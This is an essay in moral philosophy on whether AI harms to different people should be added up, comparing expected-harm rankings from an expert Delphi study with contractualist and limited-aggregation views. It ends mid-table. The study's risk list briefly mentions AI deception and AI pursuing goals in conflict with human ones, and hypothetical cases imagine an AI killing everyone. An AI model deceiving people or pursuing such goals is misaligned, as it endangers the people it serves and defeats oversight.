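# Contractualist and anti-aggregation objections to adding up AI harms across people

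## How AI risk rankings add up harm across people

In moral philosophy, aggregation means adding harms or benefits to different people into one total that decides what to do. Most methods for ranking the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on it. A government that wants to know which risks to tackle first needs some way to set a small chance of human extinction beside a faulty medical system that kills a few patients, or beside a fraud that takes a little money from each of several million people. The usual measure is expected harm: the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, summed over everyone exposed. In symbols,

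expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where hᵢ is what person i stands to lose and pᵢ is the probability of that loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, the same as a failure that is certain to kill 1,000.

Many philosophers accept multiplying each person's harm by its probability but object to adding the results across people. They argue that no one suffers the total loss, and that trivial losses to any number of people should not outweigh the death that one person faces. If harms to different people may not be added in this way, the ranking of extinction, severe harm to a few people and small harm to many depends heavily on probability. For example, if each of a billion people has an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, each has only a tiny risk to object to, yet about a thousand of them will die.

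### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A large recent ranking of AI risks shows where harms are added up across people. It comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release issued with the study in June. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

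The panel assessed 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Experts judged severity only for risks in their own fields, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The researchers described the levels separately for ten areas of harm, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights and democratic norms.

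| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
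| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, came highest at 21.5 percent, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent. The panel's five most severe risks also included the concentration of power among the owners of AI systems (18.0 percent),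 competition between developers or states (16.6 percent) and false information (12.8 percent).

The experts then rated the same risks assuming that organizations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

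These percentages are opinions and are probably high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do. The estimates also depend on the threshold for catastrophe. Forecasting tournaments that set it at 800 million deaths, instead of 1 million, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. Adding the 18 percentages would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap and, as MIT Sloan notes, the risks are not independent.

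The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity score, which multiplies each level's number by the probability the experts assigned to it and sums the results. For example, a hypothetical answer that assigned 10% to level 1, 10% to level 2, 25% to level 3, 35% to level 4 and 20% to level 5 would score 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.75 + 1.4 + 1.0 = 3.45. The top five risks had similar scores, from 3.44 to 3.49.

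This is only a rough stand-in for expected harm. Each step up the scale adds one point to the score but multiplies the financial loss by about a hundred, and by more than that at the top. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm scores 3, and so does a risk with even odds of level 1 and level 5. The first risk would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion. This helps explain how false information could score almost as high as dangerous capabilities even though its chance of catastrophe was little more than half as large.

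### What the scale implies about deaths and dollars

The probabilities are not where harms to different people get added together. That happens earlier, in the descriptions of the levels. Each financial band is a total, whoever bears it, and the physical bands count bodies. (Some legal thresholds for AI incidents also set a number of deaths beside a sum of money.)

On the scale, either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic (level 5), which implies an exchange rate of $100,000 per death. The rate is ten times higher at the start of the two levels below. Level 3 begins at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 at about a hundred casualties or $100 million, so a casualty corresponds to $1 million at both points. In an earlier draft of the scale, the catastrophic band started at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The researchers raised the dollar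 threshold after testing the questions on six experts, because some existing harms, including cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year.

A $100 billion loss shared equally among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people is about $12 each. On the numbers alone, a loss of $12 for everyone alive therefore reaches the same level as the deaths of a million people. At lower levels, a small loss for everyone can even outrank deaths. A loss of two cents each totals $164 million, which is rated severe, while 99 deaths are rated only substantial.

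Real losses do not fall this evenly, and the panel was not asked to imagine a catastrophe made up of two-cent losses. A $100 billion loss is far more likely to ruin some people and miss others. The scale's description of the top financial level begins with "economic collapse", which would also bring hunger, illness and death. The researchers warn that the descriptions at a given level may not be equivalent. They think permanent authoritarian rule, which is also at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They add that experts may have had one area of harm in mind and neglected the rest. They defend the scale by arguing that comparing 24 very different risks requires some common scale, and that they used the best one they could find.

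That is a fair defense of having a scale, but the scale still adds up harms across people, as some of the experts noticed. One objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well for society as a whole. Their lost pay comes to $100 billion, so the scale ranks one person's year without a salary with one person's death. Another expert judged that AI-assisted financial scams, at more than $20 billion a year, had already passed the catastrophic mark. Fraud reaches the top of the scale through a great many separate losses, most of them far less bad than dying, and this is the kind of adding that troubles critics of aggregation.

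A loss of $100 billion is ranked at the same level whether it takes about $12 from everyone in the world or $100,000 from each of a million people. An objector to aggregation would want to know how the loss is distributed before ranking it.

The Delphi scale treats extinction in the opposite way. The death of everyone alive would involve some 8,200 times as many deaths as the highest level requires, yet it gets the same rating as a disaster that kills just over a million people. A strict calculation of expected harm would preserve that difference, and would increase it if it also counted people who would otherwise have been born later. The scale adds up harm across people without restriction until it reaches its highest level and then stops, so the ranking doesn't show how much weight full aggregation would give extinction risk.

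### One life against many headaches

Philosophers usually discuss adding up harms using a much simpler case. A rescuer can either save one person from death or spare a very large number of people a mild, short headache, but not both. Philosophers hold three main views about what the rescuer should do.

Full aggregation is the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. Under its rule, as Kneer and Viehoff state it in *Partial Aggregation*, the value of helping a group is the severity of what each member would suffer multiplied by the number of members. If a death counts for a million units and a headache for one, then 1,000,001 headaches outweigh the death. Changing these values changes the number of headaches needed, but some number is always large enough.

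Non-aggregation is the view that we should choose the option that avoids the strongest individual complaint, however many people have weaker ones. A complaint is a person's objection to an option that leaves them worse off. Suppose a rescuer can either save one person's life or relieve many people's headaches. On this view, the rescuer should save the life, because the dying person's complaint is stronger than that of anyone with a headache. The rescuer should also save one life rather than prevent any number of people from being paralyzed, because death is worse than paralysis.

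Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, is the view that smaller complaints may be added together against a larger one only if each is close enough to it in strength. On this view, a thousand people's paralysis can outweigh one person's death, but no number of headaches can, because a headache is too minor compared with a death to count against it.

Everyday judgment sometimes supports adding up effects across people and sometimes opposes it. *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* gives an example of each. A town deciding which of two parks should get a playground should surely consider which one more children would use. But if a stagehand collapses just before an opera begins, the company must help at once, no matter how many people in the audience would face a short delay.

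Kneer and Viehoff tested how common these reactions are. They asked 77 people in the United States, recruited online, how a hospital should spend its money. It could treat ten patients per quarter with acute appendicitis, which is fatal if untreated, or a larger number with a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurts mildly about once a month. Participants could say how many cyst patients would make treating the cysts the better choice, or answer that no number would be enough, and 94 percent gave the second answer. When the alternative was a benign growth that causes constant and often severe headaches, 68 percent still gave that answer. Across six such pairs of conditions, 58 percent of participants refused to add in some cases but not in others, consistent with limited aggregation. Another 39 percent refused every time, and 3 percent never refused.

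The sample is small, and the 39 percent may be inflated because ticking "no number" is easier than thinking of a figure. These limitations less easily explain why almost no participants consistently applied full aggregation, the principle behind ranking AI risks by totals.

A popular view can still be incoherent, and the best-known argument for full aggregation challenges this reaction. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, considers a harsher case, in which the only way to relieve a vast number of people of an hour's headache is to kill an innocent person. Most people reject the killing, but Norcross argues that it would be absurd to hold that any harm worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. One person's mildly sprained ankle is not worse than headaches for billions, and one broken ankle is not worse than any number of sprains. The same reasoning applies to more serious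 harms, until some terrible injury short of death, suffered by enough people, is worse than one death. If one death is less bad than a certain number of mutilations, and those are less bad than some larger number of lesser injuries, and so on down to headaches, then one death is less bad than some very large number of headaches.

The conclusion follows only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A critic who rejects the conclusion must therefore either deny one of the links or give up transitivity. Denying a link could mean claiming that a single death is worse than any number of mutilations. Norcross asks whether anyone can seriously believe this if the number includes every sentient being in the universe. Giving up transitivity means accepting that in some choices every option is worse than some other and none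 is permissible.

Under non-aggregation, no number of smaller harms can outweigh a larger one at any step in the chain, so one person with a broken ankle must take priority over a billion people with sprains. Limited aggregation is more awkward because it allows enough smaller harms to outweigh a slightly larger one at each step, but not when the harms at the two ends of the chain are compared.

Norcross also points out that people accept such trades in practice. Raising the highway speed limit is slightly more convenient for many drivers and leads to a few deaths, and it is reasonable to think the higher limit is sometimes the better policy. A critic of aggregation can reply, as they could not in the headache case, that each driver gains some convenience in exchange for a small added risk and might well accept that trade. Whether this reply works depends on whether a complaint should reflect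 a person's chances beforehand or what actually happens to those who die.

Defenders of full aggregation also reject the charge that it treats people as mere parts of a total. Critics point out that when five people each suffer a harm, no one suffers anything five times as bad. *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues that this matters only if we assume that all the badness must occur within a single life, and that refusing to add harms means refusing to care about more than one person at a time. The argument is strong against the view that five deaths are no worse than one, but weaker against limited aggregation, which counts all five deaths and leaves out only much smaller harms, such as headaches.

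A *Summary* of Emma J. Curran's *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes two positions that critics of adding up harms can take. The first is about value, and holds that no number of small harms is ever worse than a death. The second is about duty, and holds that enough small harms would make the worse outcome, but that no one is obliged to prevent them if that would mean losing a life. Norcross's chain, at least in its original form, does not count against the second position, because the chain concerns which outcomes are better. People who hold the second position can also accept the Delphi ranking as a list of how bad various outcomes would be, but they reject the step from that list to a list of what governments and developers ought to deal with first. They would set those priorities by considering what each affected person could object to, as T. M. Scanlon does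 in contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if no one could justify it to each person it affects.

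## Comparing complaints one person at a time

Scanlon set out contractualism most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is that an act is wrong if it would violate principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. The test is whether anyone would have good enough grounds to reject a principle, even if no one ever does, so it doesn't require an actual meeting or vote.

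A contractualist tests an act by stating a principle that would permit it and considering each person who would have to live under that principle. If someone's reasons for rejecting the principle hold up against other people's reasons for wanting it, the principle fails. If every principle that would permit the act fails, the act is wrong.

A person burdened by a principle cannot always reasonably reject it, because every alternative may burden someone else more. Suppose one person would lose a finger under a principle, and somebody would lose a leg under each alternative. The first person has a complaint but cannot reasonably reject the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being. A reasonable person can withdraw an objection on learning that someone else's is more serious, but would still feel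 a pain after learning that someone else's was worse.

Scanlon also limits the grounds for objecting to personal reasons, which come from what living under a principle would mean for the person who objects. These reasons include more than welfare. Someone who bears a burden because of their race can object to the insult as well as to the burden, even if a lottery would have put the same burden on somebody else. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) also stresses that people have reason to want assurance that others will keep promises to them and stay out of their private lives, in addition to their reasons for avoiding any particular breach.

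But no one may object on behalf of a group, or on the ground that the world as a whole would be worse. Derek Parfit called the rule against group objections the individualist restriction, and urged Scanlon to drop it. The restriction leads naturally to pairwise comparison, which compares one person's complaint with one other person's, never with a group's total.

### The Transmitter Room

In Scanlon's best-known example, a television technician named Jones has touched exposed wires during the World Cup final. He cannot free himself and is receiving very painful shocks. A rescuer can save him by switching off the equipment, but millions of viewers would then miss ten minutes of the match.

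Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on where charitable money should go, tests four principles against the case. Three would leave Jones where he is: do whatever makes things go best, do whatever helps the most people, and prevent serious harm unless this brings misfortune to others. The remaining principle requires the rescuer to prevent a serious harm even if this causes many people a minor inconvenience.

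Jones can object to any of the first three principles because he would go on receiving agonizing shocks. A viewer can object to the remaining principle only because he or she would miss ten minutes of football. Jones's complaint is far stronger than any single viewer's, so no viewer can reasonably reject the principle that protects Jones. The rescuer must therefore switch off the power, however large the audience is. A defender of full aggregation, by contrast, has to accept that if enough people are watching, Jones should go on suffering.

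### Why complaints should stay separate

One argument against adding complaints together appeals to what John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid weeks of toothache, because the person who sits through the hour is also the one who benefits. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if all its members were one person. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, applies a related point from Robert Nozick to complaints: no one can complain of the total if no one suffers it.

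Curran credits the philosopher Frances Kamm with another argument, that weighing trivial complaints against someone's life is disrespectful because it fails to take seriously what that person stands to lose. Some philosophers think respect requires a rescuer not to consider the trivial complaints at all, while others think the rescuer may consider them but must not act on them.

The two arguments support different rules. The argument from respect depends on a large gap between the harms, so it does not rule out adding when the harms are similar. The argument from separateness does not depend on a gap. If it rules out adding headaches because no one suffers a million of them, it seems to rule out adding lives as well, since no one dies five deaths.

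### Taurek's coin

Taurek accepted that conclusion in *Should the numbers count?* (1977). In his main example, restated in Lawlor's *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006), someone has one supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would give the drug to the five, but Taurek denied that the number of people who would live is a reason to do so.

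Taurek began with suffering. Many people's minor headaches, he wrote, do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine." He thought the same about death, since each of the five would lose his or her own life, and none of them would lose more than David would. It would make sense to save five valuable objects over one, because we want to preserve as much value as we can, but people matter because what happens to them is important to them. Taurek also pointed out that it would be permissible to rescue a friend instead of five strangers, which is hard to explain if everyone has a duty to prevent the greater number of deaths.

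Taurek was inclined to toss a coin if he faced the choice himself, and he would have done the same with fifty people on the other side. A coin gives everyone an even chance of living, while a policy of saving the greater number gives David no chance.

Strict pairwise comparison appears to lead contractualists to the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes five swimmers stuck on one rock and a sixth on another as the tide comes in. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have equally strong objections to being left to drown. None of the five can strengthen their objection by adding that four others will drown too, because an objection can only appeal to what happens to the person making it. Only a coin toss guarantees everyone at least an even chance, so it seems to be the only policy that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon, like most people, found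 this plainly wrong.

### Breaking the tie

Scanlon's response in 1998 was the tie-breaking argument, a similar form of which Kamm had also developed. Suppose Ann is alone on one rock and Ben is alone on the other. Their complaints balance, and a coin toss is fair. Now suppose Cara is on the rock with Ben. If the lifeguard still tosses a coin, he is acting exactly as he would if Cara were not there, although her life is at stake too. Cara can object to a principle that gives her presence no weight. Her complaint breaks the tie between Ann's and Ben's, so the lifeguard must save Ben and Cara. He seems to have reached this answer without adding up lives.

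Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument still relies on a group, because Ben's and Cara's complaints outweigh Ann's only when combined. Comparing Cara with Ann alone gives a tie, just as it did for Ben. Cara's complaint breaks the tie only because Ben's is already there to offset Ann's.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as a pairwise comparison. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) replied to Otsuka by examining the different conceptions each side uses. If complaints may cancel out in pairs, with any left over deciding the matter, the tie-breaking argument succeeds. But the result then depends on how many people are on each rock, which a strict pairwise rule was supposed to exclude. *What is Wrong with Kamm's and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* goes further and argues that, by Kamm's and Scanlon's own standards,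 it is fair to save the smaller group.

Scanlon conceded Otsuka's point in 2025. He now accepts Cara's protest that her presence makes no difference as a correct criticism of strict pairwise comparison itself, though not as a further personal reason for rejecting the principle. A method based only on the strongest opposing reason cannot produce principles that take everyone's reasons into account. He still holds that only an individual with a personal reason can reject a principle, but he now requires that individual to consider everyone else's reasons.

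Suppose Ann wants to reject a principle that would permit the lifeguard to save Ben and Cara. Ben's wish to live is a reason for her not to reject it, and so is Cara's. Scanlon argues that these reasons add up in the ordinary way, like a father's reasons for going home early when his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Ann's own wish to live counterbalances Ben's, but nothing counterbalances Cara's. Ann therefore cannot reasonably reject the principle, and the lifeguard may save Ben and Cara.

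Showing that the lifeguard must save Ben and Cara takes another step. Cara cannot treat Ben's reason as her own, so it cannot strengthen her case for rejecting a principle that permits saving Ann. But it can counterbalance Ann's reason, because if Cara rejects the principle, Ann will die but Ben will live. Nothing then opposes Cara's own reason to live, so she can reject the principle. Ben can reject it on the same grounds, so the lifeguard wrongs each of them if he saves Ann.

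This gives contractualists a duty to save the greater number, but requires them to give up strict pairwise comparison. An individual must still make the objection, but whether it succeeds depends on the numbers. Otsuka was right that contractualists could not combine this duty with strict pairwise comparison, at least in the way Scanlon first tried. Scanlon acknowledges that the change narrows the difference between contractualism and utilitarianism.

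It also reopens the Transmitter Room problem, because the viewers' reasons could now add up against Jones. Scanlon replies that a rescuer need not consider a stranger's brief enjoyment when someone else is in agony. He is appealing to relevance, the idea that a complaint counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing complaint.

A similar question is what can break a tie. In one of Kamm's cases, a rescuer can save one person's life, or save a different person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many philosophers think the rescuer should still toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé's explanation, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, is that without the sore throat, fairness would give each of the two people an even chance of living. No number of sore throats could justify taking that chance away, but saving another life could.

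Tie-breaking does not solve every problem with pairwise comparison. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines a doctor with three pills and four patients who have lost the use of all their limbs. For three of the patients, one pill would restore the use of both arms, and further pills would do nothing. The fourth would regain the use of one limb with each pill, up to three limbs.

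Suppose the doctor plans to give all three pills to the fourth patient. Moving one pill to another patient would restore two of that person's limbs and leave the fourth patient with one fewer working limb, so pairwise comparison favors the move. The same is true of the second pill and the third, until the fourth patient has none. But compared with the original plan, the fourth patient has now lost the use of three limbs, and no one else would have lost more than two. The fourth patient therefore has the strongest complaint, and pairwise comparison favors giving all the pills back. Whatever the doctor does, pairwise comparison favors some other option. Otsuka argues that this cycle is a problem for Scanlon's 1998 view as well as for those who, like Taurek, deny that numbers count.

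### Three comparisons between AI harms

The effect on a ranking of AI risks is easiest to see when all the harms are certain. Suppose each harm below will happen unless we prevent it, and we can prevent only one in each pair.

| Pair of harms | Strongest complaints | If the strongest complaint decides | If harms add up without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's death, or one death | Death on both sides | Tie | Prevent everyone's death |
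| Everyone's death, or a trivial harm to billions | Death against a trivial harm | Prevent everyone's death | Prevent everyone's death |
| One death, or a trivial harm to billions | Death against a trivial harm | Prevent the one death | Prevent the trivial harm, if enough people would suffer it |

Comparing complaints one person at a time still ranks extinction above minor harms. If one AI system would kill everyone and another would take two cents from everyone, each person's complaint against the first is far stronger than anyone's complaint against the second. One person's death is enough to settle the comparison, without adding up 8.2 billion deaths. Full aggregation gives the same answer, since both systems harm the same number of people. Rethink Priorities argues that contractualists should fund malaria prevention before work on extinction risks, but that argument depends on how little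 the extinction work changes any one person's chances of survival.

The ranking changes when the choice is between one death and a trivial harm to billions. Suppose, in a global version of the Transmitter Room, that a faulty AI medical system will kill one patient, while an automated fraud will take two cents from everyone alive. At the Delphi scale's middle rate of $1 million per casualty, the fraud's total loss of $164 million is 164 times as bad as the death. Under pairwise comparison, preventing the death comes first because the patient's complaint is stronger than that of anyone who would lose two cents. This would be true even if the fraud affected a trillion people.

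The strongest complaint any one person could have against everyone dying is equal to the strongest complaint against a single death, because no one can lose more than their own life. Extinction is 8.2 billion times as bad as one death when measured by expected harm, but this difference disappears when we compare only what the worst-affected person would suffer.

In the most literal version of this choice, the tie does not matter. If everyone is going to die, that includes the one person we could have saved from the other danger. She will die at about the same time whichever danger we prevent, so preventing extinction is better for everyone else and no worse for her. A skeptic about numbers can accept this. Otsuka notes that such a skeptic can consistently hold that we should save two people rather than only one of them, because that is better for someone and worse for no one.

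Saving one person conflicts with saving everyone else only if that person would otherwise survive the catastrophe. Suppose that an AI system is about to kill everyone except one woman in a sealed bunker, and that the only way to stop it will kill her. If we follow Taurek and toss a coin, there is an even chance that the rest of humanity will die. Scanlon's tie-breaking argument and his newer argument both avoid this. The woman's complaint offsets one other person's, which leaves billions of equal complaints, so we must save the billions.

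The tie-breaker favors saving the larger group but doesn't reflect how much larger it is. The answer would be the same with two lives against one. Kamm has observed that failing to save the larger group is a greater wrong when more people are in it. Scanlon can agree, but only in the sense that we would wrong more people, since the deaths of the others don't strengthen any one person's complaint.

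The tie-breaker in its 1998 form also requires the complaints to be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from Parfit in which we can spare either one person a hundred years of agony or a million people a hundred years minus a day each. The one person has the strongest complaint, so under strict non-aggregation we should help that person and leave the million to suffer. Similarly, in the bunker case, if the woman's death would be slightly more painful than anyone else's, her complaint is the strongest and we should let everyone else die, which few people could accept.

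A contractualist might reply that two such terrible fates create equally strong complaints, so the tie-breaker can apply after all. But an extra day of agony is a serious harm, even to someone who has suffered for almost a century, and it is hard to see why it should make no difference. The example is a strong reason to reject strict non-aggregation, though it does not show that two-cent losses should ever outweigh a life.

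### What we should do and which outcome is worse

These conclusions are all about what someone ought to do, and they do not settle which outcome would be worse. Curran illustrates the difference with a driverless train about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but doing so will make all the passengers late. It seems clear that she must stop the train however many passengers there are, even if enough lateness would add up to the worse outcome. *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) similarly describes limited aggregation as the idea that very strong individual complaints sometimes make it wrong to bring about the best outcome.

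Contractualism is only a theory of what we ought to do. Curran points out that it doesn't rank outcomes, because it allows only personal reasons, and an outcome being worse overall is not a personal reason. A contractualist can therefore accept or deny that enough lateness would be worse than a death. Taurek's position is more radical in this respect, since he denied that five deaths are a worse outcome than one.

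A contractualist can agree that everyone's death would be billions of times worse than one death. There may be reasons to prevent extinction that do not depend on anyone's complaint, such as the loss of everything that later generations might have made or discovered. Scanlon can accept that such reasons exist, because he does not claim that what we owe to each other is the whole of morality. But they cannot be anyone's grounds for rejecting a principle, so they do not directly affect whether an act wrongs anyone.

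## When smaller harms may be counted together

The idea of relevance gets Scanlon out of the Transmitter Room, but it leaves open how serious a smaller harm must be before it counts against a larger one. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, "claim" being another word for a complaint. The rule has five clauses:

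1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a complaint against not being helped.
2. Complaints compete if we cannot satisfy them together.
3. A complaint is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A complaint is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest complaint it competes with.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant complaints, weighted by their strength.

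The third clause considers both how much a person stands to gain or lose and how well off they are, and neither always comes first. A large gain for someone moderately well off can support a stronger complaint than a small gain for someone worse off, so the worst-off person may not have the strongest complaint. When the loss is the same, such as a year's pay, someone without savings has a stronger complaint than someone with plenty.

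The limit on adding comes from the fourth clause. Voorhoeve puts no number on "strong enough", but the simplest way to make the clause exact is to choose a fixed fraction, r, between 0 and 1:

complaint i counts toward option X if sᵢ ≥ r × Mₓ

score of X = the sum of sᵢ over every complaint that X satisfies and that counts

Here sᵢ is the strength of complaint i, and Mₓ is the strongest complaint that X would leave unsatisfied. The option with the highest score wins. If r is 0, every complaint counts and the result is full aggregation. If r is 1, a complaint counts only when no competing complaint is stronger, so the strongest complaint determines the outcome, and the number of complaints matters only when the strongest competing complaints are equally strong.

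Setting the fraction slightly below 1 avoids the worst results of strict pairwise comparison. In Parfit's agony example, the million people's complaints are almost as strong as the one person's, so they all count and together outweigh it. The rest of humanity likewise outweighs the woman in the bunker, even if her death would be slightly more painful. Unlike Scanlon's tie-breaker, the rule also reflects the size of a catastrophe, since everyone's death counts 8.2 billion times as much as one death.

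Voorhoeve applies the rule to harms that are certain, that have natural causes and that a public body could prevent. Someone is usually to blame for AI harms, so the victims may have further complaints against whoever is responsible. But a regulator who did not cause the harms, and can only choose which to prevent, is in much the same position as a health official. The rule is harder to apply to small chances of death, because a person's complaint might be as strong as a complaint about certain death, or it might be weaker because death is unlikely.

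### How far people may favor themselves

A cut-off for which smaller harms count needs a justification. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) starts from two ways of treating people as equals. One is to add their complaints together, because everyone's well-being matters equally. The other is pairwise comparison, which weighs each person's complaint against one other person's at a time and so respects the separateness of persons. Aggregate Relevant Claims is a compromise that favours the larger total of complaints, unless this would depart too far from what the strongest individual complaint supports.

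To decide whether a smaller complaint is relevant, we imagine that we have it and a stranger has the larger one. We give our own interests as much weight as morality permits, and the stranger's only as much as it requires. The smaller complaint is relevant if we could then decently put our own relief ahead of the stranger's.

Suppose a man is about to become paraplegic and a stranger is about to die of an illness. The man can pay to prevent one of these, and no one else can help. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but morality doesn't require the man to give up the use of his legs. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death. If the man were only about to get a headache, he would have to save the stranger, so a headache is irrelevant to death.

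The test shows whether people really disagree about who should come first. Someone facing paraplegia and someone facing death can each reasonably want to come first. Someone facing a headache has to agree that the dying person comes first, even after favoring himself as much as he is permitted to. In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer imagines how a rescuer might explain this to the headache sufferer. The sufferer would have had no right to spare himself the headache if it meant the other person would die, so he can hardly complain that a rescuer with no special concern for him did not spare him either.

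On this view, saving a life takes priority over preventing many headaches because the headaches give no reason at all to let someone die, not because their total is too small. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, describes the dying person's complaint as disabling the headaches, which would still be a reason to act if the alternative were saving a finger.

Voorhoeve also reports a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. About 64 percent said enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a young adult's death but no number of day-long headaches could. Another 31 percent said neither could, and 4 percent said both could. The proportions are close to those Kneer and Viehoff found, though people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

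Some critics reply that such intuitions are unreliable because nobody can picture such vast numbers. *The Relevance View* (Mann, 2026) defends limited aggregation against this objection. The objection is weaker where the numbers are modest. Suppose a million headaches were enough to outweigh a death. We can imagine everyone in a large city having a headache, and most people would still save the life.

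### Objections to the test

John Halstead objects that the test is ad hoc, since anyone can adjust two conflicting approaches until together they give the popular answers. Voorhoeve replies that principles and judgments about cases properly support each other, and that the test relies on an independently important distinction between what people may and may not insist on for themselves.

Halstead also argues that the test begs the question. We fail to sympathize with the headache sufferer's complaint only because we compare it one to one with the death, and a defender of full aggregation refuses to make that comparison. Voorhoeve accepts that the test assumes pairwise comparison has some merit. He uses the test to explain which departures from the strongest complaint are most serious. This answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves the test unable to give Norcross, who defends full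 aggregation, a reason to change his mind.

Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, argues that a person's concern for himself is the wrong kind of reason for an official to act on. Suppose an official can save either Ben's arm or Carol's life. Ben might be permitted to save his own arm if the choice were his, but the official would not be saving their own arm. Ben can accept that the official should save Carol, so his permission to favor himself seems not to affect what the official should do.

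Steuwer answers that an official who considers each person's position must include the self-concern that comes with it. People can set that concern aside, but an official may not assume that they have. This explains why Ben is entitled to have his complaint heard, but it doesn't fully explain why an impartial official should stop counting his complaint exactly where his permission to favor himself ends.

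Another objection concerns choices among three groups. Suppose we can save one person from death, a thousand from paraplegia or a billion from losing a finger, and that a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. If we can help only the second or third group, we should help the billion people. If it then turns out that we could save the dying person instead, the lost fingers no longer count and we should prevent the paraplegia. Whom we help therefore depends on whether we could have saved the dying person, even though that person dies either way. Critics find it strange to call this respect for the dying person.

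Voorhoeve replies with an everyday case that has the same structure. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker. That would be generous but is not your duty, and you would rather live alone. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may not break that promise just to keep your privacy, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. If you have to share your home anyway, you would rather do more good by it, so you take in the asylum seeker. The friend's request has changed what you may do, even though he doesn't get the room.

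The case shows that an option nobody chooses can rule out another. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to save the rule. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve fails to solve the problems caused by the rule's circular pattern of choices. Mann keeps the idea of relevance but applies it only between two options at a time, so a lost finger can be a reason to choose one option over a second but not over a third.

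Daniel Hausman objects on practical grounds that public health systems treat minor ailments while people still die of serious ones, and few people protest. Voorhoeve points out that minor ailments sometimes have grave complications, and that taxpayers may be willing to pay more for a system that covers them, in which case treating them takes nothing from anyone else. People do protest when the money comes out of the same fixed budget. In 1990, Oregon officials setting priorities for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, recommended capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and there was an outcry. An AI regulator with a fixed number of investigators is in a similar position to Oregon.

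### Four AI harms

Suppose a regulator can stop only one of two faulty AI systems. One is a diagnostic system that will miss an infection and kill one patient. The other might be a warehouse robot that permanently disables workers, a screening program that wrongly rejects applicants so that each loses a year of work, or a telephone assistant that briefly annoys callers. The strengths in the table are illustrative, and each harm is certain unless the regulator prevents it. The last four columns give the number of people who would have to suffer each harm before preventing it took priority over preventing the one death.

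| Harm | Strength | r = 1/2 | r = 1/20 | r = 1/100 | r = 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
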